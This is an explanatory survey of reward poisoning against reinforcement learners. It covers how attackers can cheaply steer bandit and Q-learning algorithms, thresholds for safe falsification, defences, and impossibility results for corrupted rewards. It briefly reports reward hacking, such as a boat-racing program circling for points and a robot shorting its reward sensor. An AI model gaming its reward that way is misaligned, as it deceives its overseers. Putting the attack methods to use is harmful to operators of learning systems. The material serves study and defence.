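# Game-theoretic best-response learning under deceptive rewards

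## What is a deceptive reward, and what is a best response?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and does more of whatever has scored well. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what other people decide. Both fields apply when someone outside the system can influence its rewards and would benefit if it learned the wrong behavior. The system then has to work out which actions are good while also judging how far to trust the rewards.

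Suppose the software on a shop's website, the *learner*, recommends one of two products to each visitor and learns from clicks. A click counts as a reward of 1, and no click as 0. When shown, product A is clicked by 6 visitors in 100 and product B by 4 in 100, so with enough visitors the software would learn to show A. Now the seller of B, the *attacker*, pays for three extra clicks per hundred displays of B. The learner counts 7 clicks per hundred displays for B against 6 for A, and switches to B. The *true reward* of showing B, by which the shop should judge its software, still averages 0.04, but the *observed reward* averages 0.07. The attacker's *target policy*, the behaviour it wants the learner to adopt, is "always show B".

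A seller can also distort the data on a competitor's ad. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe bots that run searches to bring up an ad but don't click it, so that the ad looks unpopular and its competitor gains. Google's *About invalid traffic* lists both such displays and automated clicks as invalid traffic.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

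The recommender faces the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward.

That gap in the data causes trouble even when everyone is honest. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A greedy learner tries each action once, then keeps choosing whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second action gives nothing on its first trial, so the learner never tries it again and loses 1/4 per round on average from then on. A learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing actions that look bad. Whoever controls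 a few early rewards can also strongly influence which actions the learner tries again.

In many problems, an action also changes the situation in which the learner acts next. A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A *policy* π gives the learner's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its *expected return* is the average of the total reward r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

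Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8, entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the best policy, the middle cell has a value of 0.976 and the first cell has a value of 0.857, although no move out of the first cell earns a reward directly. Both values come entirely from the reward for entering the last cell, so an attacker who halves that reward also halves the apparent value of both cells.

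### Noise, accident and deception

Observed rewards drift away from true ones for more than one reason, and the standard remedy, averaging, deals with only one of them.

Random noise is the harmless kind of reward error because the individual errors are independent and as likely to push the average up as down, so they mostly cancel over many observations. Over 10,000 displays of product A, the measured click rate will typically differ from the true rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. With a hundred times as many displays, the typical error falls to a tenth of that.

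Accidental errors do not always average out. Google's list of invalid traffic includes the second click of a double-click, and Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that gets worse reviews for a while because of construction next door. If the software counts both clicks, the measured click rate will be too high however many visitors arrive. But the people who cause these errors have no stake in the result, so once an engineer finds an error and corrects for it, they will not change their behavior to get around the correction.

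Neither of these advantages applies to strategic deception. The seller of B chooses how many clicks to buy, when, and for which product, in order to make the average wrong. After 10,000 displays the learner estimates that B earns about 7 clicks per hundred, and after a million its estimate is the same, with higher confidence. If the shop discards clicks from one set of addresses, the seller can rent others.

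Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, make the same distinction between malicious falsification and unintentional error, and describe an attacker by its objective, its information and the actions available to it. Attackers range from "omniscient", knowing the true payoff of every action in every state, to "blind", observing nothing. They call an attack "stealthy" if it falsifies the payoff of a given action in a given state the same way every time. Under such an attack, the learner's estimates converge to false values without the fluctuations that might have raised suspicion.

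Theorists often limit the attacker with a *corruption budget*, a cap on how much, or how often, the attacker may change rewards. Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change to any action's reward in each round and require the sum of these changes over all rounds to stay below some number C.

### Two routes to a misleading reward

The bought clicks are a case of *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker changes the true reward after the learner acts but before the learner sees it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write the poisoned reward as r + δ, where r is the true reward. One of their examples is a chatbot that learns from the mood of its users' replies. If it compliments a user and the user feigns anger, the chatbot records a negative reward for a good sentence. In Huang and Zhu's example, a drone's reward depends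 on its distance from a destination, so an attacker can falsify the reward by faking the GPS signal.

The other route leaves every reward genuine. The attacker is itself a participant, and it chooses its behaviour so that accurate observations mislead the learner. Clickbait is an example. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) models vendors who write their own item descriptions and thereby choose their click rates. The clicks come from real people, but the recommender also cares about the item's value after the click, and a vendor can raise the click rate without changing that value.

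*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) compares the two routes in a small game. The attacker plays a or b, and the learner plays a, b or "do nothing". The learner earns 1 for matching the attacker, 0 for a mismatch, and r, a value between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. Normally the attacker's side plays a, so the learner should play a and earn 1. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

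An attacker who can poison rewards can get the learner to do nothing by reporting a reward slightly above 1 for it. An attacker who can only use its own play has to make both matching actions, a and b, worth less than r, the reward for doing nothing. If the attacker plays a with probability p, the learner earns p on average from a and 1 − p from b, so the better of the two is always worth at least 0.5. The attack can therefore work only if r is above 0.5 and the attacker randomises. With r = 0.6, the attacker can succeed by playing a and b with equal probability. The learner then correctly concludes that doing nothing is best and earns 0.6 instead of 1.

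The second route is weaker because the rules of the game limit what the attacker can bring about. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that it is nevertheless more practical, since rewards are often internal to the learner and out of an outsider's reach. It also leaves every entry in the records correct, so a defence that searches them for tampering will find none.

### Responding to an opponent

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do or what the player believes they do. Let u(π, σ) be the learner's expected payoff when it plays policy π and the attacker plays σ. Then π is a best response to σ if no other policy gives a higher u against σ.

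In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins a point from the attacker if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Against an attacker who shows heads 70% of the time, heads earns the learner an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round and tails earns −0.4, so heads is the best response.

Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, in which the payoffs always add up to zero, so when one player gets +1, the other gets −1. In a *general-sum* game, the payoffs can add up to anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet both players do worse when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

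The seller of B wants B on the page and would rather not pay for clicks. It does not want the shop to lose money, so not every attacker is a zero-sum opponent. If B were the better product, the seller and the shop would agree about what to show.

A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. In matching pennies, a learner that shows heads half the time earns (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0 on average, whatever the attacker does. Always showing the same side could earn it −1. Zero is the best average it can guarantee, so the even mix is its *maximin strategy*, the one with the highest worst-case payoff. Randomising is useful because the opponent can respond to the learner's strategy; against a known opponent, some single action always does at least as well as a mixture.

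The discussion so far takes the attacker's strategy σ as given, but the central difficulty of the subject is that the learner doesn't know σ. It has only observations, which the attacker may have partly shaped. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner whose opponents never change faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods apply, but that this is no longer true once the opponents learn too. Deception makes the problem harder because the attacker can change its behaviour to exploit what the learner infers. For example, a learner might study a record of 1,000 rounds of matching pennies in which the attacker showed heads 700 times, and then commit to heads. If the attacker shows tails from the first live round onward, the learner loses a point every round, even though the record was accurate and heads was the best response to it.

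A learner can prepare for the worst instead of guessing, but it may earn less. In the 70% example, the even mix gives up the 0.4 per round that a correct guess would have earned. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two actions may lead to a state worth 10. The first reaches it with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with probability exactly 0.7. The first is better on the midpoint estimate (7.5 against 7) but worse in the worst case (6 against 7). More data about the average outcome will not settle which to pick, because the choice depends on whether something hostile sets the probability. Much of game theory, including its various equilibrium concepts, consists of rules for what each side may reasonably assume about the other.

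### Regret, and two learning rules

Theorists usually score a learner over many rounds by its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with a stated benchmark, most often the best single action in hindsight. A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per round that falls to zero as the rounds accumulate. In the shop, 10,000 displays of A would bring 600 real clicks and 10,000 displays of B would bring 400, so a learner that always shows B has a regret of 200 in true rewards. Its regret in observed rewards is zero, because it observes 700 clicks for B and would have observed 600 for A.

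The benchmark is also awkward when opponents react, since the seller might have behaved differently if the learner had shown A. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that researchers have proposed several variants of the measure.

*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, is one of two common learning rules in this field. For each action, it adds a bonus to the average observed reward, then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, for rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 log(2KT²/q) / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action and q is the accepted chance that the bounds fail. With two actions, 2,000 rounds and q = 0.05, an action with an average of 0.60 over 900 trials scores 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. An action with an average of 0.30 over 100 trials scores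 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93, so UCB picks it. If that action isn't good, further trials shrink its bonus until UCB stops picking it.

The UCB bonus accounts only for sampling error, under the assumption that each action's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A false reward shifts the average without increasing the bonus. UCB is also deterministic, so an attacker who has seen the same data can predict the next action.

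*Exp3* (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) does not assume a fixed distribution, and it chooses actions at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After each round, it estimates the chosen action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, and it counts the loss of every other action as zero. The division makes up for the rounds in which an action's loss is not observed. If an action is chosen one time in five, each of its observed losses is multiplied by five, so its estimated loss is right on average. Exp3 then multiplies each action's probability by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose two actions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, η is 0.1, and the second action is chosen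 and earns a reward of 0.5. Its estimated loss is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and its probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.16.

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, compare UCB and Exp3. When rewards are random draws from fixed distributions, UCB's regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as log T. Exp3's regret bound grows with √T, but it holds even when an adversary sets the rewards. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, so, constants aside, Exp3's bound is much larger than UCB's if nobody is attacking. Lykouris and colleagues point out that a few corrupted observations early on can mislead UCB, and that Exp3 cannot take advantage of rewards that are mostly uncorrupted.

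Exp3's guarantee also has a limit. Foster and Rakhlin prove it for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, but it bounds regret measured in the rewards that the learner receives. That is enough when those rewards change unpredictably but are the learner's true rewards, though not when some of the clicks are bought. With three extra clicks per hundred displays of B, Exp3 drifts towards B just as UCB does. Its regret per display ends up almost zero when the bought clicks are counted, while the shop loses two real clicks in every hundred displays.

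## How does an attacker steer a learner that trusts its rewards?

The seller of product B in the shop example chose an expensive method. It bought three clicks for every hundred displays of B, so once the software shows B to nearly everyone, the seller has to buy about 30,000 clicks for every million displays. If the seller stopped paying, B's average would fall back towards 4 clicks per hundred and the software would eventually return to A.

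If the seller could instead delete clicks on A, removing three of A's six clicks per hundred displays would make A look worse than B. The seller would need to delete clicks only when the software shows A. If the software learns to favor B and shows A only 10,000 times in that million displays, the seller would delete 300 clicks.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) built the first attacks on two popular bandit rules, using an asymmetry between raising and lowering rewards. In their model, the attacker can subtract an amount α from each reward. The attack cost is the sum of |α| over all rounds, and the attack succeeds if the learner picks the target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the attacker raises the target's reward, the attack cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, because a successful attacker has to change the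 reward in nearly every round. If the attacker lowers the other rewards instead, fewer changes are needed as the attack takes effect, because the learner stops trying those actions.

### What it costs to fool two common rules

One of the two rules, *ε-greedy*, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Designers usually shrink ε in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. If ε is exactly 1/t, the learner explores about 10 times in 10,000 rounds and about 14 times in a million.

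The attacker can't prevent those exploratory rounds, so it aims to make the learner choose the target action in all the others. Whenever the learner tries a non-target action, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to hold that action's running average below the target's, with a margin for sampling error. It can do this without knowing the true averages. Each time, it subtracts roughly the gap between that action's true average and the target's, so the total grows with log T, plus a smaller term for noise. Jun and colleagues simulated two actions whose averages differed by 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner chose the worse action 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

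An attacker can steer UCB with even less manipulation of its rewards. The version that Jun and colleagues study gives each action a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards, t is the current round, and n is the number of times the action has been tried. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the run lasts a million rounds. After one trial, an action's bonus never exceeds 3 × 0.1 × √13.8, or about 1.1. If the attacker makes that trial look a little more than 1.1 worse than the target's average, the learner never tries the action again during the run. For a run of ten billion rounds, the gap needs to be only about 1.4. In a simulation of ten million rounds, the learner chose the target 156 times without the attack and in all but 2 rounds with it.

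To choose the size of that one false reward, the attacker must know how long the run will last. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) removes this requirement with an attack that pushes an action's average reward further down each time the learner returns to it. The total change to the rewards still grows only as about √log T, and Zuo proved that no successful attack on UCB can do much better. Against ε-greedy, the total must grow at least in proportion to log T, because the learner keeps choosing the other actions at random and each choice needs another false reward. Growth of log T is faster than for UCB, but log T is still tiny next to T.

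These figures apply when the attacker may report any number. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, no single report can be 1.1 below the target's average, and a click record can hold only a 0 or a 1. Jun and colleagues say that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. The shop's software is therefore somewhat safer than the √log T result suggests, but the general reason why an attack that lowers rewards needs little total change still applies to it.

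### Why a good learner is cheap to fool

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give that reason in a form that covers any no-regret learner. The attacker leaves the rewards of the target policy alone and lowers the others until the target looks better than every alternative by some gap e. It then pays only when the learner deviates from the target. Each deviation adds at least e to the learner's regret, measured in observed rewards, so

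number of deviations ≤ regret / e.

Suppose e is 0.1 and the learner's regret after a million episodes is 1,000. The learner has deviated in at most 10,000 episodes, or 1% of them. If its regret grows with √T, then after 100 million episodes its regret is 10,000 and it has deviated in at most 100,000 episodes, or 0.1%. If the size of each alteration is capped, the average amount the attacker alters per episode also falls towards zero.

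A guarantee of low regret makes a learner attractive when its rewards are honest, but it also limits the number of rounds in which an attacker has to alter them. The attacker doesn't need to know which learning rule it faces. Jun and colleagues show that, for any bandit rule whose regret grows with log T, subtracting the same constant from every non-target reward steers the learner to the target action if and only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between an action's true average reward and the target's. An attacker who doesn't know that gap has to guess high and alter the rewards more than necessary.

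### When the environment resists

The argument assumes that the attacker can create the gap e without changing the target's own rewards. This is easy when the learner keeps a separate average for each action, but it may be impossible when the learner generalises from one action to another.

Suppose an advertising system assumes that an ad's reward is proportional to its size. A small ad earns 0.3, one twice as large earns 0.6, and the attacker wants the system to show the small one. If the system shows the small ad almost always and sees its true reward of 0.3, it will estimate 0.6 for the large ad. The attacker can falsify the occasional reward for the large ad, but the many unaltered rewards for the small ad outweigh those changes. To make the small ad look better, the attacker would have to make the estimated reward per unit of size negative, for example by reporting −0.1 every time the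 system shows the small ad. That means lowering each of those rewards by 0.4 for as long as the attack lasts.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this kind of obstacle into an exact test for *linear MDPs*, which are Markov decision processes with more structure. A list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes each action a in each state s. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

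- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value under θ† exceeds that of every other action by at least ε. The value counts later rewards as well as the immediate one.
- The rewards of the target actions in those states stay the same, so that following the target costs the attacker nothing.
- The length of the vector θ† is at most √d, which keeps the false rewards within bounds.

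Let ε* be the largest gap that meets these conditions. The target policy can be attacked with little manipulation if and only if ε* is above zero. In the advertising example, ε* is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

The proof of the negative half uses LSVI-UCB, a UCB-style learner for linear MDPs with no special defence against corruption. If LSVI-UCB follows the target policy almost always and the total falsification is small relative to T, its estimates along the target's path stay close to the truth. The linear model extends those estimates to other actions, so the learner can keep choosing the target only if suitable false weights exist. If they don't, the attacker's total falsification must be proportional to T. This does not protect every learner, because an advertising system choosing between the same two ads could still be steered with little falsification relative to T if it ignored size and averaged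 each ad's rewards separately.

The experiments test whether the condition is predictive outside problems that are linear by construction. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used an existing method to learn features that make three simulated control tasks approximately linear. They then chose target policies that defeat the purpose of each task: a two-legged runner should run backwards, a car should climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum should stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. Because training is random, different runs on the same task produced some features that the test classed as vulnerable and others that it classed as robust. They collected 100 cases of each class per task and attacked each case for up to 20,000 episodes.

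| Task | Attack succeeded, "vulnerable" cases | Attack failed, "robust" cases |
|---|---|---|
| Runner (Half-Cheetah) | 100% | 91% |
| Car (MountainCar) | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

These percentages are based on the policy the learner ended up with. A second measure, whether the amount by which the attacker altered the rewards levelled off, gave similar results. The test is therefore a good predictor, but the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases classified as robust. The test's result also depends on the features as well as the task, so a designer can't declare a task safe for every choice of features.

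Computing ε* requires knowledge of the environment. For an attacker who lacks it, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack that first uses the learner's experience to estimate the necessary information. Under certain technical conditions, the attack's cost over T episodes grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, so the attack is still practical without knowledge of the environment, though its cost is higher.

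### How large each falsehood must be

An attack can include large individual alterations even if their total is small, as the attack on UCB does. If a monitor rejects implausible rewards, the attacker needs to know how much it can achieve with small alterations.

Most work on this question concerns *Q-learning*. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′.

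Huang and Zhu bound how far a stealthy attack, one that falsifies costs consistently, can move the Q-values the learner settles on. They work with costs, so lower is better. If every falsified cost is within x of the true cost, every Q-value ends up within x/(1 − γ) of its true value. This bound is the sum x + γx + γ²x + …, the effect of an error of x at every step.

The bound implies that an attacker can never make the learner adopt the target policy if every alteration to the rewards stays below (1 − γ)D. Here D is the smallest change in the Q-values that would make the target policy look best, measured by the largest change to any entry.

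In Huang and Zhu's example, a controller learns when to open the turbine valve of a reservoir with three water levels. The attacker wants the valve shut at the top level, so that the reservoir overflows. At that level, the true Q-value is 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it. These values differ by 35.32, so at least one must change by 17.66 or more to close the gap. Since γ is 0.8, the safe radius is 0.2 × 17.66, or 3.532.

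An operator who relied on that radius would be safe but would greatly overestimate the danger here. In this model, a full reservoir with its valve shut stays full, so the true long-run cost of shutting the valve is five times the one-step cost of 30. An attacker who can change every cost by up to x can lower that total to 5(30 − x) and raise the best policy's total to −26.61 + 5x. Shutting the valve then appears to have the lower total only when x exceeds 17.66, which is five times the certified radius.

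The effect of a false cost depends on where it is applied as well as on its size. Huang and Zhu show that changing the cost at the middle water level can make the controller open the valve at the lowest level, where it should store water. They also find that an attacker who can change only the cost at the top level can make the controller keep the valve shut there and open it at both lower levels, whatever the true costs at those levels are. If the reported cost of a full reservoir is high enough, the controller will avoid filling it. An attacker can therefore still steer the controller when defenders check rewards only in the states where a mistake would be dangerous. Finding the smallest change that makes a learner adopt a given policy is a separate optimisation problem, which defenders can also use.

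### Safe and attackable alterations

Huang and Zhu's analysis requires the false rewards to be consistent. Zhang and colleagues instead let the attacker choose a new alteration, of size at most Δ, at every step. They show that the Q-values still end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values, although they may never converge. The attacker now tries to minimize the number of steps at which the learner's preferences differ from the target policy, so there is no penalty for continuing to alter rewards after the learner has adopted that policy.

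The running example is a corridor of five cells. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right end gives 1, so the learner should always go right. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. With γ = 0.9, the attacker's prospects depend on where Δ falls among four thresholds.

| Threshold | Definition | Value in the corridor | Meaning |
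|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the next best | 0.0069 | Below it, the learner ends up with the truly best policy |
| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, in any state, between the best action and the best target action | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place |
| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × the same largest gap | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed scheme of false rewards installs the target policy |
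| Δ₄ | Found by simulation | 1 | Above it, a much faster attack works |

The first two thresholds follow from the bound on the Q-values. The attacker can lower the best action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise another action's value by at most the same amount, so it can't reverse their order if the gap is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). In the corridor the relevant gap is about 0.139, which gives a threshold of 0.1 × 0.139 / 2 ≈ 0.0069.

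The theorems don't cover caps between Δ₂ and Δ₃, and with γ = 0.9 the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one. In experiments on the corridor, Zhang and colleagues found attacks that succeed with a cap of 0.1, which narrows the range for the real boundary to between 0.0069 and 0.1. The smallest reward in the problem, in magnitude, is the −0.1 for a single move, so guaranteed safety here requires a cap below a fourteenth of that size.

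Zhang and colleagues conclude from the formulas that designers should choose rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the others. This helps if something outside the designer's control fixes the cap on the attacker's alterations. Multiplying every reward by ten achieves nothing if the attacker can also multiply its alterations by ten.

### Watching the learner learn

The attack behind Δ₃ is *non-adaptive*, meaning that the attacker fixes a false reward for each state and action in advance, then waits for the learner to encounter them. An ε-greedy learner explores by occasionally acting at random, and in a long corridor it may need exponentially many steps in the number of cells to try every action in every state.

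An *adaptive* attacker also reads the learner's current Q-values. At each step, Zhang and colleagues' version alters the reward just enough to change which action the learner prefers. It first leads the learner to the target state farthest from the start and fixes its behaviour there, then moves on to the next target state without changing the behaviour already fixed. If the attacker targets only a few states, the number of steps the attack needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

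In 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps each in the five-cell corridor, the learner departed from the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps under the non-adaptive attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker had the advantage of a higher cap, 1 rather than 0.2, but adaptive attacks also did better in some tests with equal caps. With a cap of 2 and corridors of 3 to 12 cells, the number of steps off the target policy grew exponentially with corridor length under the best non-adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues found, but linearly under the adaptive attack. At a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

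Keeping the Q-values secret and limiting the size of rewards work best as defenses when combined. Secrecy denies the attacker the information it needs to adapt, and the limit removes most of the benefit of having that information. Neither makes the learner safe, because the slow attack needs no access to the Q-values while it runs.

### Several learners at once

When several learners interact, an attacker has to arrange all their incentives together. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who edits a game's payoffs so that one chosen combination of actions becomes its only Nash equilibrium. The outsider may use only values from a fixed list, such as win, draw and loss, because an unfamiliar number would be easy to spot. The paper measures the size of the attack by the total change to the payoff table.

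Take a zero-sum game with two rows and two columns. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

The attacker wants the players to choose top-left. When the column player chooses Left, the row player has no reason to prefer Top to Bottom. For top-left to be the only equilibrium, it must give the row player more than bottom-left does, and the column player must lose less there than at top-right. These three cells therefore need three different values, and Han and colleagues prove that three values are always enough in a two-player zero-sum game. The attacker can either raise top-left from 0 to 1 or lower bottom-left from 0 to −1, each of which changes one payoff by 1.

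In general-sum games, the outsider needs only two reward values and can give each player the higher one for the target action and the lower one for anything else, whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, suppose the outsider wants both players to cooperate and may use any whole number from 0 to 5. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 2 more than cooperating, so making cooperation the better choice requires changing the rewards by a total of 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 more, so the required change is 2. The total change is 5 per player, or 10 for both. Han and colleagues point out that a benevolent policymaker could make the same calculation as an attacker.

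These analyses count each edit once, as if the attacker changed the payoffs before play and the players knew the new ones. If the players instead learn the payoffs by playing, and the attacker has to falsify each reward as it arrives, the two edits to the zero-sum game are no longer equally good. Raising the top-left payoff means changing a reward by 1 in almost every round, while lowering the bottom-left payoff means doing so only when the row player strays from the top row, which no-regret players do less and less often. The attacker faces the same choice as between buying clicks on B and deleting clicks on A.

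Han and colleagues also suggest that a defender can deter the attacker by checking the payoffs diligently and catching small changes. This in effect lowers the attacker's net gain from every edit, and if it lowers it enough, the attacker does best to leave the game alone. For example, suppose the new equilibrium gives the attacker a gain of 3 and making the edit subtracts 1. The attacker will go ahead unless the risk of discovery subtracts more than 2 further. They offer this defence as a remark and do not model the checks or the burden on the defender.

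When an attacker falsifies rewards one at a time, an auditor's chance of detecting it depends on which rounds they check. In Jun and colleagues' simulations of UCB, the attacker makes a large change to an action's reward near the start and changes little afterwards, and the learner then almost never returns to that action. An auditor who samples recent rounds at random will find almost only genuine rewards for the target action. The false rewards are in the early records of the actions the learner gave up.

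## When is defence impossible, and what makes it possible?

The attacks described so far work on learners that assume every observed reward is the true one. A more cautious learner would ask which true rewards could have produced each observed reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no policy, even a cautious one, has a useful guarantee unless the learner can assume something about how the rewards may be false. They then looked for assumptions that would be enough.

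The *corrupt-reward MDP* is a Markov decision process with an added corruption function. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Another example is a real program for a boat-racing game, which learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring highly while losing every race. Neither example involves an attacker, but the mathematics is the same whether the corruption is accidental or deliberate.

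The learner knows only that its environment belongs to a given class. Its regret is how much less true reward it earns than a policy chosen with knowledge of the actual environment, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret across the class.

### The mirror-image argument

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. The proof pairs each environment with its mirror image.

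1. Take any environment, with true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s. In its mirror image, the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
2. The observed reward in the mirror image is C′_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original. Since a policy can respond only to states and observed rewards, it behaves identically in both.
3. If the policy earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.
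4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image the best policy earns t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. Now choose the original environment so that M − m is as large as possible. That difference is the largest regret that any policy can suffer anywhere in the class, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

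Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0. If both readings are true, it should shower. If both are false and the true rewards are reversed, it should bake. A robot that showers for a share p of the time loses 1 − p per step in the first case and p in the second, so the lowest loss it can guarantee is 0.5 per step, by splitting its time evenly as in matching pennies. The proof works for any number of steps, so a longer record doesn't help.

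With more options, the learner's worst-case loss rises above the theorem's factor of one half. If a learner can move freely among n states and all of them show the same reward, there is at least one state where it spends at most 1/n of its time. That state may be the only one with a true reward of 1, in which case the learner loses at least 1 − 1/n per step.

The same symmetry appears in recent work on language models that learn from an automatic checker, which marks each answer right or wrong. In the simplified model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 1. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards 0, and if J is zero, it drifts. Swapping which answers are right and which are wrong, while keeping the checker's verdicts the same, reverses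 the sign of J, so no one can tell from the verdicts alone whether training is raising or lowering accuracy. That requires outside knowledge of whether the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

A designer might accept a false reward if maximising it never reduced the learner's true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues (2022), who call a pair of reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. When the learner can vary its policy continuously, for example by adjusting the probabilities of its actions, an observed reward that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. When the learner chooses from a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable rewards exist under a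 mild condition on the list. Restricting the learner to a finite list can therefore help, though someone still has to find such a reward.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Suppose the attacker can corrupt only two of n risky states. Everitt and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the learner can move to any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Specifically, for every level d between 0 and 1, at most a share d of the risky states have a true reward below d, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

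A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates those probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. Its average regret per step can still be 1 − 1/n, as high as that of a learner that simply maximises observed reward.

A learner faces five states with observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Once it has visited all five, it learns nothing from further visits. If its probabilities then favour the state showing 1, it goes there and stays. It would have seen the same numbers if that state were truly worth 0.2 and the state showing 0.2 were truly worth 1. In that case only two states are corrupt, and good states are as common as before because two rewards have swapped places. The learner earns 0.2 per step there when it could earn 1, a regret of 0.8. With 100 states the regret is 0.99. A learner that distrusts high readings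 and settles on the state showing 0.2 does just as badly when every reading is correct.

This is a worst case, and it requires prior probabilities that make one state strictly the best after exploration, as nearly all priors do. The Bayesian learner does as well as any learner can on average over environments drawn from its own prior. But an attacker doesn't draw the environment from that prior, and it can corrupt the state the learner will settle on if it can work out which state that is.

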